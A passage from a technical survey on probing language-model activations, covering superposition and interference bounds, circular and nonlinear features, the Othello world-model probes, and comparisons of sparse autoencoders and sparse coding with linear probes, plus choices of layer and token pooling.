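A linear probe can fail even when the feature has plenty of variance and labelled examples are unlimited. A model may represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, in which case their vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues named this *superposition* in a 2022 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained a small model to compress five features into two dimensions. The model kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when each was rarely active.

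The cat example shows what goes wrong. The vector $(1,-1)$ recovered "cat" exactly by cancelling happiness. Suppose some texts are also in French, and French has the representation vector $(0,1)$. An exact probe $b$ for "cat" now needs

$$b\cdot(1,0)=1,\qquad b\cdot(1,1)=0,\qquad b\cdot(0,1)=0.$$

The first and last conditions force $b=(1,0)$, which breaks the middle one. This is a linear representation without linear accessibility.

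No probe of any kind could always succeed here, because a happy text and a French text about a cat both have the activation $(1,1)$. But if each text has at most one of the three features, a linear probe can detect cats by checking whether the first entry exceeds the second by more than 0.5. Superposition therefore depends on *sparsity*, meaning that only a few of the possible features are active in any one text.

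### How interference adds up

Even if a probe vector $b_i$ gives its own feature the correct weight, every other feature $j$, with value $z_j$ and representation vector $a_j$, adds $z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)$ to the reading. The sum of these errors is the *interference*. Suppose 20 features, including the target, are active with value 1, and the probe vector's dot product with each of the other 19 representation vectors is ±0.05. If all 19 dot products have the same sign, the interference has magnitude $19\times0.05=0.95$, so the target's reading could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.95, depending on the signs. If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels and its typical size is $\sqrt{19}\times0.05\approx0.22$.

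Even the smaller figure matters when a feature is rare. If the interference is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.22, the probe has an AUROC of about 0.999, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags about 1% of the texts without the feature. If one text in 1,000 has the feature, the probe raises more than ten false alarms for every correct detection. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes most of the false alarms but makes the probe miss about one true case in eight.

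More dimensions reduce the overlaps. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.05 for $d=400$. Interference from $k$ active features is therefore about $k/\sqrt d$ when their contributions have the same sign and $\sqrt{k/d}$ when the signs are random. To keep interference below a fixed level, $d$ must grow in proportion to $k^2$ in the first case but only to $k$ in the second.

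### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Garg and colleagues worked out what a linear readout requires in the worst case. They consider $m$ features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most $k$ are active at once, and require every reading to be within $\epsilon$ of the true value for every possible combination.

Without the restriction to linear probes, the answer comes from *compressed sensing*, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. About

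$$d=O\!\left(k\log\frac mk\right)$$

dimensions suffice for exact recovery. The decoder looks at all the feature values that would produce the observed activation and picks the set with the smallest total absolute value.

For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions must be at least

$$d=\Omega_\epsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk\right),\qquad\text{and that}\qquad d=O_\epsilon\!\left(k^2\log m\right)$$

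is enough. The symbols $O$ and $\Omega$ leave out constant factors, which here depend on $\epsilon$.

A nonlinear decoder needs fewer dimensions because it can identify which features are active in each text and subtract their contributions. A linear probe uses the same weights on every text, so those weights must limit interference from all $m-1$ other features at once.

The proof that $k^2\log m$ dimensions suffice uses random representation vectors, with each feature's own vector as its probe. If every overlap is below $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active features cannot cause an error above $\epsilon$. The chance that one pair of random vectors overlaps by more than $\epsilon/k$ is at most $2e^{-d\epsilon^2/2k^2}$. There are about $m^2/2$ pairs, so all of their overlaps are likely to be below $\epsilon/k$ if $d$ is a large enough constant multiple of $k^2\log m/\epsilon^2$.

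The lower bound has to rule out every choice of representation and probe vectors, including cleverly chosen ones:

1. Put all the overlaps $b_i\cdot a_j$ into an $m\times m$ table. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most $d$.
2. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If $d$ is too small, every group of $m/(4k+1)$ features therefore contains a pair with an overlap above $\epsilon/k$.
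3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that there are very many such pairs. At least one probe must overlap this strongly with $2k$ other features.
4. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign. A text with exactly those $k$ features active pushes the reading off by more than $\epsilon$.

A version of the lower bound also applies to yes-or-no features when the probe only has to put each text on the correct side of a threshold. Adding an offset and applying an increasing function, as logistic regression does, makes no difference because neither changes which of two texts scores higher.

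### A million features

The table evaluates the three formulas for a million features, using natural logarithms and leaving out the constants.

| | Formula | $k=10$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for nonlinear recovery | $k\log(m/k)$ | 115 | 216 |
| Necessary for linear recovery | $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ | 500 | 1,445 |
| Enough for linear recovery | $k^2\log m$ | 1,382 | 5,526 |

These numbers show how the requirements grow, but they are not actual dimension counts. With the constants from Garg and colleagues' random construction, an error limit of 0.5 and 20 active features, the last entry would be about 88,000 dimensions. Doubling the number of active features quadruples that figure, while doubling the number of stored features to two million raises it by only 5%.

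The lower bound also requires $\epsilon>\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt m$. With a million features and $k=20$, it applies only to error limits above 0.2. With $k=100$, it applies only to limits above 2.24, but a probe that always outputs zero is never wrong by more than 1. So the theorem does not support the formula's figure of 20,000 dimensions for $k=100$ at any useful level of accuracy.

The proof of the threshold version does not cover the example either. Garg and colleagues state the result for $k<\sqrt m$, which would include $k=100$, but step 2 of the proof requires $m>4k^3+k^2$, or about four million features here.

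### Why the theorem leaves room for probes

Under the same theorem, a model can store an enormous number of linearly readable features if few are active at once. With 8,192 dimensions, as in the largest Llama 2 model, and an error limit of 0.5, the random construction can store about 780 million features when at most five are active. With at most ten active, the guarantee drops to 167, fewer than the 8,192 features the model could store at right angles to one another. The construction is probably far from the best possible, but the drop shows how strongly its guarantee depends on $k$, the maximum number of features active at once.

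The theorem also covers all features and combinations together, so a model could still give one important feature its own direction, at right angles to everything else. A probe for that feature would have no interference.

A probe's average score depends on typical texts, and these can be much easier than the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one set of active features and gives every feature a random direction. All $m$ readings are then within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if there is no other noise and

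$$d\ge\frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

For a million features, 20 active, an error limit of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 3,060 dimensions. The smallest Llama 2 model has 4,096. The requirement grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$ because overlaps between random directions mostly cancel. Some sets of 20 features will still have overlaps that add up, which the guarantee allows for.

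Vompa acknowledges that the connection to real language models is speculative. Models may give related features similar directions. "Christmas" and "December", for example, often occur together, so overlapping directions could make each easier to detect. That overlap doesn't help in a text about Christmas in July. A probe can therefore have a high average score and still fail on unfamiliar combinations of features.

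### Features that need more than one direction

Interference can make a feature with a single direction harder to detect, and some features have no single direction at all. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) define a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, as dog breeds might.

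They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, clusters of similar directions revealed circles with the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models used these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers trained a linear probe with two outputs, $\cos(2\pi t/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi t/7)$, where $t$ is the number of the day. They used it to move an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this affected the model's answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation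 with one from a prompt about the other day.

A conventional probe could easily miss this circular structure. Suppose the activations contain a perfect circle and a researcher fits a linear regression to the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The best possible $R^2$ is 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but six apart in the labels. A linear regression that predicts the cosine and sine of the day's angle would reach 1. The choice of categories also matters, since a straight line can separate the weekend from the other days but can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

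Engels and colleagues point out that the circle is still linear in a weaker sense, because it lies in a two-dimensional plane that linear probes can read. Lee and colleagues list harder cases, such as recurrent networks that represent a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion. A single linear boundary cannot separate an inner layer from one that surrounds it.

### Does syntax need a nonlinear probe?

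Research on grammar seems to provide another example of information that linear probes miss. A *structural probe*, introduced by Hewitt and Manning in 2019, predicts how far apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical tree. It learns a matrix $B$ so that the distance between two words' activations after multiplication by $B$,

$$D_{ij}=\lVert Bx_i-Bx_j\rVert,$$

matches the number of steps between the words in the tree.

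White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced this with a distance based on the radial basis function (RBF),

$$\sqrt{2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)},$$

which has no additional learned weights. On multilingual BERT, the RBF probe found more of the correct links between words in all six languages tested. The gains ranged from 2.6 percentage points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also found an RBF probe more effective than a linear one on BERT.

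White and colleagues' result does not establish their conclusion that BERT encodes some syntax nonlinearly. For any given $B$, the RBF distance increases whenever $D_{ij}$ does, so both distances put the pairs of words in the same order. The algorithm that builds the tree uses only this order, so the RBF probe's $B$ would have produced the same trees with the ordinary distance. The linear probe could therefore have matched the RBF probe's score, but its training led to a worse $B$.

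The likely reason is that the RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on close neighbours, which matter most for finding links. White and colleagues describe this effect when discussing their other measure, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. On that measure, the RBF probe beat the linear one in only three of the six languages. Two other nonlinear distances did not consistently help either. The comparison is good evidence that a linear probe can score low because of its training objective, but weak evidence that syntax is nonlinear.

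### The Othello board

With the Othello model mentioned earlier, the labels were the problem. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model to predict legal next moves from the sequence of moves alone, and its error rate was 0.01%. They then tested whether its activations revealed the state of each square (black, white or empty).

Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than their 27% on an untrained copy of the model. A perceptron with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

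Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The table gives the highest accuracy across all layers.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Perceptron | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
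| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same result, with linear accuracy rising from 90.8% to 99.5% across the layers.

A short calculation shows why the original labels failed. Let $s$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The piece is black if $st=1$ and white if $st=-1$. If all four combinations are equally common, $s$ and $t$ both average zero for black pieces and for white pieces. The two classes then have the same mean, so a linear probe trained on $s$ and $t$ cannot improve on a constant guess. This is the same "exactly one of two" problem that a perceptron could solve with two hidden units. The black-and-white probe still reached 75% partly because it could recognise empty squares, which have the same label in both schemes.

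In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda trained a linear probe only on positions in which the same colour was about to move, so "black" and "mine" either always matched or always differed. The probe was almost perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the remaining positions after he swapped its outputs.

The directions for "mine" and "yours" also affected the model's moves. Nanda and colleagues added them to the activations to change a piece's owner, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it, slightly better than the 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated method. The perceptron's success therefore suggested that the activations contained the information needed to work out a piece's colour, and the perceptron had probably combined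 that information itself.

### How to interpret a failed probe

A low score shows that one kind of probe, trained in one way on particular labels and activations, did not recover the feature. If the probe had enough data and a suitable penalty, a single neuron in the next layer could not pick out the feature in one step either, because it also starts by computing a weighted sum. Several neurons together still could, as the multilayer perceptron did with the colour of Othello pieces.

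Before concluding that the model lacks the feature, a researcher can try several checks:

- **Estimation:** Add examples and weaken the penalty. If the held-out score keeps improving, the first probe was badly estimated.
- **Interference:** Compare short, simple texts with longer ones that mention many things. A much higher score on the simple texts is consistent with interference, although they may also be easier in other ways.
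- **Labels:** Split the data by a second feature that might reverse the label's meaning, such as whose turn it is, and train a probe on each part.
- **Shape:** For cyclical features, predict a cosine and a sine. For other features, try several outputs or categories before settling on a single number.
- **Nonlinearity:** Train a small perceptron and run the same perceptron on an untrained copy of the model. If it succeeds only on the trained model, look for simpler features that it could be combining.

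If all of these fail, absence becomes more plausible but is still hard to prove. Nanda and colleagues found that even their accurate Othello probes got worse near the end of games. By then, the model often identified all the legal moves before the layer where the complete board became readable. It may have stopped computing the full board because it no longer needed it, or it may have found another method because the full board was too hard to compute, and the probes could not show which.

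A low probe score also does not mean that a model will perform badly on tasks that seem to require the feature. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared syntax probes with direct tests of grammar on 32 open models. The probe results did not predict how well the models handled the grammar.

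## Whether sparse decomposition separates more than a linear probe

A linear probe uses the same weights for every text, so some researchers first decompose the activation into a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, then train the probe on the coefficients. If each direction matched one feature, a probe for cats would need only one coefficient, and the happiness feature would not affect its output.

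The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Engels and colleagues used to find the circle of weekdays. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$h=f\big(W(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat x=Dh+b.$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a *code* $h$, which has many more entries than $x$. Researchers call these entries *latents*. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat x$, a sum of the columns of $D$ (the dictionary's directions) weighted by the latents. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible and uses no labels.

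The function $f$ sets most latents to zero. In a ReLU SAE, it sets negative values to zero, and the training loss penalizes the latents' total size. A TopK SAE instead keeps a fixed number of the largest latents.

An SAE's encoder computes each latent from a single weighted sum, which makes it fast but gives it some of a linear probe's weaknesses. If two directions overlap, finding one active should reduce the evidence for the other, and a single weighted sum can't make that correction.

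*Sparse coding* makes the correction by solving a separate problem for each activation:

$$\min_h\ \tfrac12\lVert x-Dh\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the latents' absolute values. (Here $x$ has already had any offset subtracted.) A standard algorithm starts with every latent at zero and repeats the update

$$h\leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(h-\eta D^{\top}(Dh-x)\big).$$

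The term $Dh-x$ is the current error. Multiplying it by $D^\top$ shows which latents should rise or fall to reduce it, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The function $S_{\eta\lambda}$ then moves every latent towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping at zero. A latent can become active early and return to zero once another explains the activation better. FISTA, a faster version of this algorithm, typically needs 100 to 300 updates per activation.

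Sparse coding needs a dictionary. If nobody knows the right one, the researcher alternates between solving for the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs improve probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. Their main results use existing SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 3,584-dimensional activations. These SAEs have about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents.

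They encoded the activation on each prompt's last token and kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. They then trained a logistic regression on those latents. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses the same rule to select latents.

The baselines were five kinds of probe on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the top principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and multilayer perceptrons. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score, as a practitioner might, because picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have favoured the SAEs. They measured the chosen method's test AUROC with and without SAE probes among the options.

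With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions.

| Condition | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain from SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples have the feature | No meaningful average gain |
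| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with translated or altered test prompts | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data did not resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on their French translations. The latent was not active on the French phrase at all, so it had detected the English words rather than their meaning. Removing latents that another language model judged irrelevant raised the probe's AUROC on the French prompts by just 0.024.

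Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such an advantage. Their SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when every method read only the last token. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still read only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that learned how to weight the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

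SAEs did help to find a confound in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. But the researchers could have found this without an SAE, because an ordinary logistic regression also gave its highest scores to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

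Human labels may not match the features a model represents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating activations from known features. Logistic regression on the raw activations reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. But the training and test activations came from the same distribution, so the comparison did not test unfamiliar combinations.

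### When training leaves out a combination

Unmixing should help most with unfamiliar combinations of features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses three features in two dimensions to illustrate the problem. If the features are, for example, cats, happiness and French, a linear probe can fail.

Suppose each feature has a strength between 0 and 1, and the three representation vectors are 120 degrees apart:

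$$a_{\text{cat}}=(1,0),\quad a_{\text{happy}}=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\quad a_{\text{French}}=\big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

The training texts are either cat and happy or happy and French. The probe has to detect whether the strength of "cat" is above 0.5. The vector $(1,1/\sqrt3)$ does this perfectly, because its reading is

$$z_{\text{cat}}-z_{\text{French}},$$

and no training text combines cats with French. Now take a French text about a cat, with strengths of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.6 for "French". The reading is 0.3, so the probe misses the cat. If the strengths are uniformly distributed, the probe is 62.5% accurate on such texts and misses three quarters of the ones it should detect.

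Sparse coding finds the true code for these texts if it has the correct dictionary and doesn't allow negative strengths. The three vectors add up to zero, so any other code that gives the same activation must add an equal amount to all three strengths. The true code therefore has the smallest total.

In their main experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated 50 to 10,000 features. They drew the representation vectors at random and used fewer dimensions than features. The label was whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5. In training, the first feature appeared only alongside features from the first half of the list. In the test data, it was always active and appeared alongside features from the second half.

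With 100 features and ten active at once, each of the other first-half features is active in about 18% of the training examples that contain the first feature and about 10% of those that don't. A probe can therefore improve its training score by giving these other features positive weights, but this no longer helps on the test data.

With up to 500 features, the linear probe was 83% accurate on the new combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Sparse coding reached 92% with a learned dictionary and about 97% with the true dictionary. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

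The learned dictionary became much worse as the number of features grew. With 10,000 features, the average correlation between its latents and the true features fell to about 0.3, and its accuracy dropped below the linear probe's. Sparse coding with the true dictionary still worked almost perfectly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck.

In tests, replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary left the correlation with the true features between about 0.15 and 0.4, whereas sparse coding with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. Better inference does not help much when the dictionary's directions are wrong. TopK SAEs were an exception in small simulations, where their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones.

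Barin-Pacela and colleagues changed their explanation between versions of the paper. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they blamed the SAE's encoder and wrote that solving for each input separately helped substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In the updated text, they blame the dictionary, although in the appendix they still describe some improvement from replacing the encoder. The evidence for a dictionary problem is strong, but the encoder may contribute too.

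A shortage of data may also partly explain the failure with many features. The simulations that varied the number of features used 5,000 training examples, even when there were 10,000 directions to learn. Only the simulations with 100 features varied the amount of data. In those, going from 100 to 1,000 examples raised the correlation for learned sparse coding from about 0.5 to 0.98, while SAEs improved little or got worse, even with 100,000 examples.

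The simulation also suits sparse coding unusually well, because every activation is a sum of a few features with no noise, and the features other than the first have no meaningful relationships to one another. A language model's activations may not have this structure.

### Small differences on Pythia and Gemma

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared the methods on two language models, using eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. The table gives test accuracy averaged over three random seeds, with standard deviations for Pythia-70M and standard errors for Gemma-2-2B.

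| Model | Linear probe | SAE | Learned sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21 ± 0.16% | 92.21 ± 0.02% | 92.38 ± 0.07% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62 ± 0.04% | 94.63 ± 0.05% | 95.79 ± 0.06% |

On Pythia-70M, the ranges for sparse coding and the linear probe overlap. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding scored higher on six of the eight datasets, but none of the eight differences reaches two standard errors. The average difference of 0.17 percentage points is about 2.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence with only three seeds. These ranges also don't include uncertainty from the choice of test texts.

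Sparse coding's lead over the SAE on Gemma-2-2B is much clearer. It averages 1.16 points, about 15 standard errors. Only the differences for programming languages and news topics are within two standard errors. The linear probe also beat the SAE on seven of the eight datasets. Sparse coding therefore seems to recover roughly what the SAE lost, without clearly improving on the raw activations.

None of these datasets tests new combinations, so they could not show the advantage that sparse coding had in the simulation.

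### Massive activations distort how SAEs are judged

Some SAEs may perform poorly despite excellent scores on the usual quality metrics, which measure how much of the activations' variance the SAE reconstructs. Many language models produce *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few dimensions, often on the first token of a text. These can put almost all of the variance along the first principal component.

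*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much error this can hide. Let $w_1$ be the first component's share of the variance and $U$ the share of total variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the SAE reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, the share it misses elsewhere is

$$U_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{U}{1-w_1}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component accounts for 99.888% of the variance ($w_1$), and the SAE leaves 0.037% unexplained ($U$). The SAE therefore explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside the first component, where most of the information about a text's content is likely to be.

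Massive activations also make some latents look important when they are mostly accidents of training. Let $v$ be the direction of the first component and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. An SAE can reconstruct $v$ by adding equal amounts of

$$(\cos\theta)\,v+(\sin\theta)\,u\quad\text{and}\quad(\cos\theta)\,v-(\sin\theta)\,u,$$

because the parts along $u$ cancel. A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents but not their size, so it has little reason to prefer one choice of $u$ to another. Removing one of the two latents breaks the cancellation and can badly disrupt the model. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Among 50 latents chosen at random, about 27 would have had no match.

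The paper's remedy is to subtract the first component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But this made little difference to probe accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on four tasks: film sentiment, product sentiment, news topic and emotion.

| Probe input | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
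|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 80.0% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| First component removed | 80.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| First component only | 38.2% | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| 20 latents, standard SAE | 75.1% | 79.4% | 78.9% |
| 20 latents, SAE without first component | 74.8% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

Removing the first component changed the raw probe's accuracy by at most 0.17 points in any of the eight models tested, so it was almost useless for these tasks. Probes on 20 latents from the standard SAEs were 5 to 7 points less accurate than probes on the raw activations. Part of that gap comes from using so few latents, since using 100 narrowed it to between 1 and 4 points. Correcting for massive activations changed the 20-latent average by less than one point in every model, so massive activations do not explain the gap here.

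A probe score is also a poor measure of how well an SAE has learned its dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of some SAEs at random values throughout training. Probes on five of these SAEs' latents scored only 3 to 8% lower than probes on fully trained SAEs.

### Parts of speech in groups of latents

An SAE might still help show where a feature is stored. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for latents that correspond to grammatical categories. They ran about 252,000 tokens of English text through LLaMA-3-8B, encoded the activations from layer 30 with an SAE of 131,072 latents, and trained probes for 17 parts of speech.

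| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 88% |
| Raw activations, layer 30 | 92% |
| Raw activations, layer 0 | 88% |
| Random tag for each distinct word | 54% |

The last row is Hewitt and Liang's control task. Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the 34-point gap that word identity plays only a minor role, but the layer-0 result makes this doubtful. At layer 0, a token has the same vector in every sentence, so a probe can reach 88% without using any context. Words with similar grammar may have similar vectors, which would help a probe predict real tags but not random ones. The control shows that the SAE probe did more than memorise arbitrary labels, but not that it learned anything about a word's role in its sentence.

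The latents did not separate the parts of speech cleanly either. For each category, the researchers ranked the latents by their weight in the probe and kept just enough for at least one to be active on 95% of that category's tokens. A classifier using the resulting 498 latents in total reached 87 to 89% accuracy. Replacing half of them with random latents lowered this to 69%, so the selected latents carried information about grammar.

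Many of the latents selected for one part of speech were also active on others. Bondielli and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 if a category's latents are active only on its own tokens and about 0.06 if they are equally active on all 17 categories. The average was 0.27. This is partly due to the selection rule, which favours latents that cover a category but does not directly penalise them for being active elsewhere. Categories with few words, such as determiners, needed fewer latents, but a latent for each common word would produce the same pattern without any general representation of the category. The researchers claim only that SAEs help to locate information, not that they make better probes.

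### The missing test on language

For texts like those in the training set, these results give little reason to replace a linear probe on raw activations with an SAE probe, since the raw probe is simpler and usually at least as accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues' results on translated and altered prompts also count against SAE probes on data that differ from the training set. Anyone proposing a sparse method should therefore compare it with a well-tuned raw probe.

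There is much less evidence on new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of features in natural language. Recent work still relies on more familiar tests. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), for example, evaluates new SAE designs on SAEBench's 36 classification tasks and on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets in the standard condition. A method that handled new combinations well could look no better than a linear probe on all of these tests.

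Researchers already run such tests on images. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained classifiers on some combinations of visual features and tested them on others. Pretrained models did better than a network trained from scratch but still struggled, and all of them improved when the training set contained a greater variety of combinations.

Devbunova's prompts, which include both tests and ordinary use in each of two formats, could provide a small version for language. Training on three of the four combinations and evaluating on the fourth would allow a fair comparison between raw activations, SAE latents and sparse codes.

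## Choosing the layer and token position

Whether a probe uses raw activations or sparse codes, the researcher first has to choose which layer and token position to collect activations from. A feature may be easy to read on one token and absent from the next, or readable at layer 10 but not at layer 2. Trying every combination and reporting the best one inflates the score.

### What the last token can contain

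Researchers often put each text into a fixed template, such as "Review: … Sentiment:", and save the activation on the last token, which here is always the colon. At layer 0, the colon has the same activation in every prompt, so no probe can beat a constant guess. (Some older models, such as GPT-2, add a vector for the token's position at layer 0, which can reveal the length of the text.)

Information about the review can reach the colon only through *attention*, the part of each layer that copies information from earlier tokens. Suppose the label is whether the review contains the word "terrible". A probe on that word's token can succeed at layer 0, while a probe on the colon starts at chance and improves once some layer has copied the information there. The rise in accuracy may therefore reflect only information being copied to the colon, rather than a gradual computation. Sahoo and colleagues'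 probe for kinds of reasoning also read the last token of each prompt, so its rise from near chance to 100% may have the same explanation.

Probing a second position can help separate the two explanations. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, asked 16 open models about the spelling of words, with prompts such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". One probe read the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Another read the tokens of "cat" in a sentence that wasn't about spelling. The researchers tested both probes on new words and compared them with a baseline that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

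In all 16 models, probes on the word's own tokens predicted its first, last and most frequent letters better than the baseline did. For the last letter, 73% of this advantage was already present at layer 0. At the answer position, accuracy had an early bump at about 10% of the model's depth. This bump was similar in models of every size and may simply reflect spelling information from the neighbouring word. Accuracy rose again in the second half of the network, and this rise was much stronger in larger models.

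Copying alone does not easily explain the late rise, because in larger models the answer position became more informative than the word. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the probe for the last letter beat the baseline by 43 percentage points at the answer position and 34 at the word. In the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 26 and 31. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the larger models compute something new, combine information from several tokens of the word, or put the information in a form that suits a linear probe.

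The results for word length are better evidence that models assemble a feature at the answer position. The probe did no better on the word's own tokens than guessing the length from the set of letters, but it beat that baseline by 38 points at the answer position when the prompt included three worked examples.

### Last token, average or attention

A probe for a whole text can read only the last token, or it can combine all the tokens. *Mean pooling* averages the activations before applying the probe, which for a linear probe gives the same result as averaging the tokens' scores. *Attention pooling* learns which tokens to weight most:

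$$\text{score}=\sum_j \alpha_j\,(v\cdot x_j),\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_j+cj}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot x_i+ci}}.$$

The vector $v$ reads the feature, $q$ selects relevant tokens, and $c$ gives more weight to later or earlier ones. If $q$ and $c$ are both zero, the probe uses mean pooling. If $c$ is very large, the probe reads only the last token. The probe is no longer linear because the weights $\alpha_j$ depend on the activations.

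Whether averaging helps depends on how many tokens carry the feature. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens, the feature moves $k$ of them by $m$ along the probe vector, and each token has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average moves by $km/n$ and has noise $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{km}{\sigma\sqrt n}.$$

If noise is independent across tokens, averaging activations over a text of 100 tokens gives ten times the signal-to-noise ratio of a single informative token when every token carries the feature, but only a tenth of that ratio when just one does. Noise in real tokens from the same text is correlated, which makes averaging less effective.

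In EleutherAI's *attention probes*, a blog post from an open research group, mean pooling beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. Attention probes with eight sets of weights mostly beat mean pooling on the first collection but were not clearly better than last-token probes on the second. A last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe, so training evidently did not always reach the simpler solution. Mean probes also improved when EleutherAI used a different optimiser, so a badly trained baseline could make attention pooling look better than it is.

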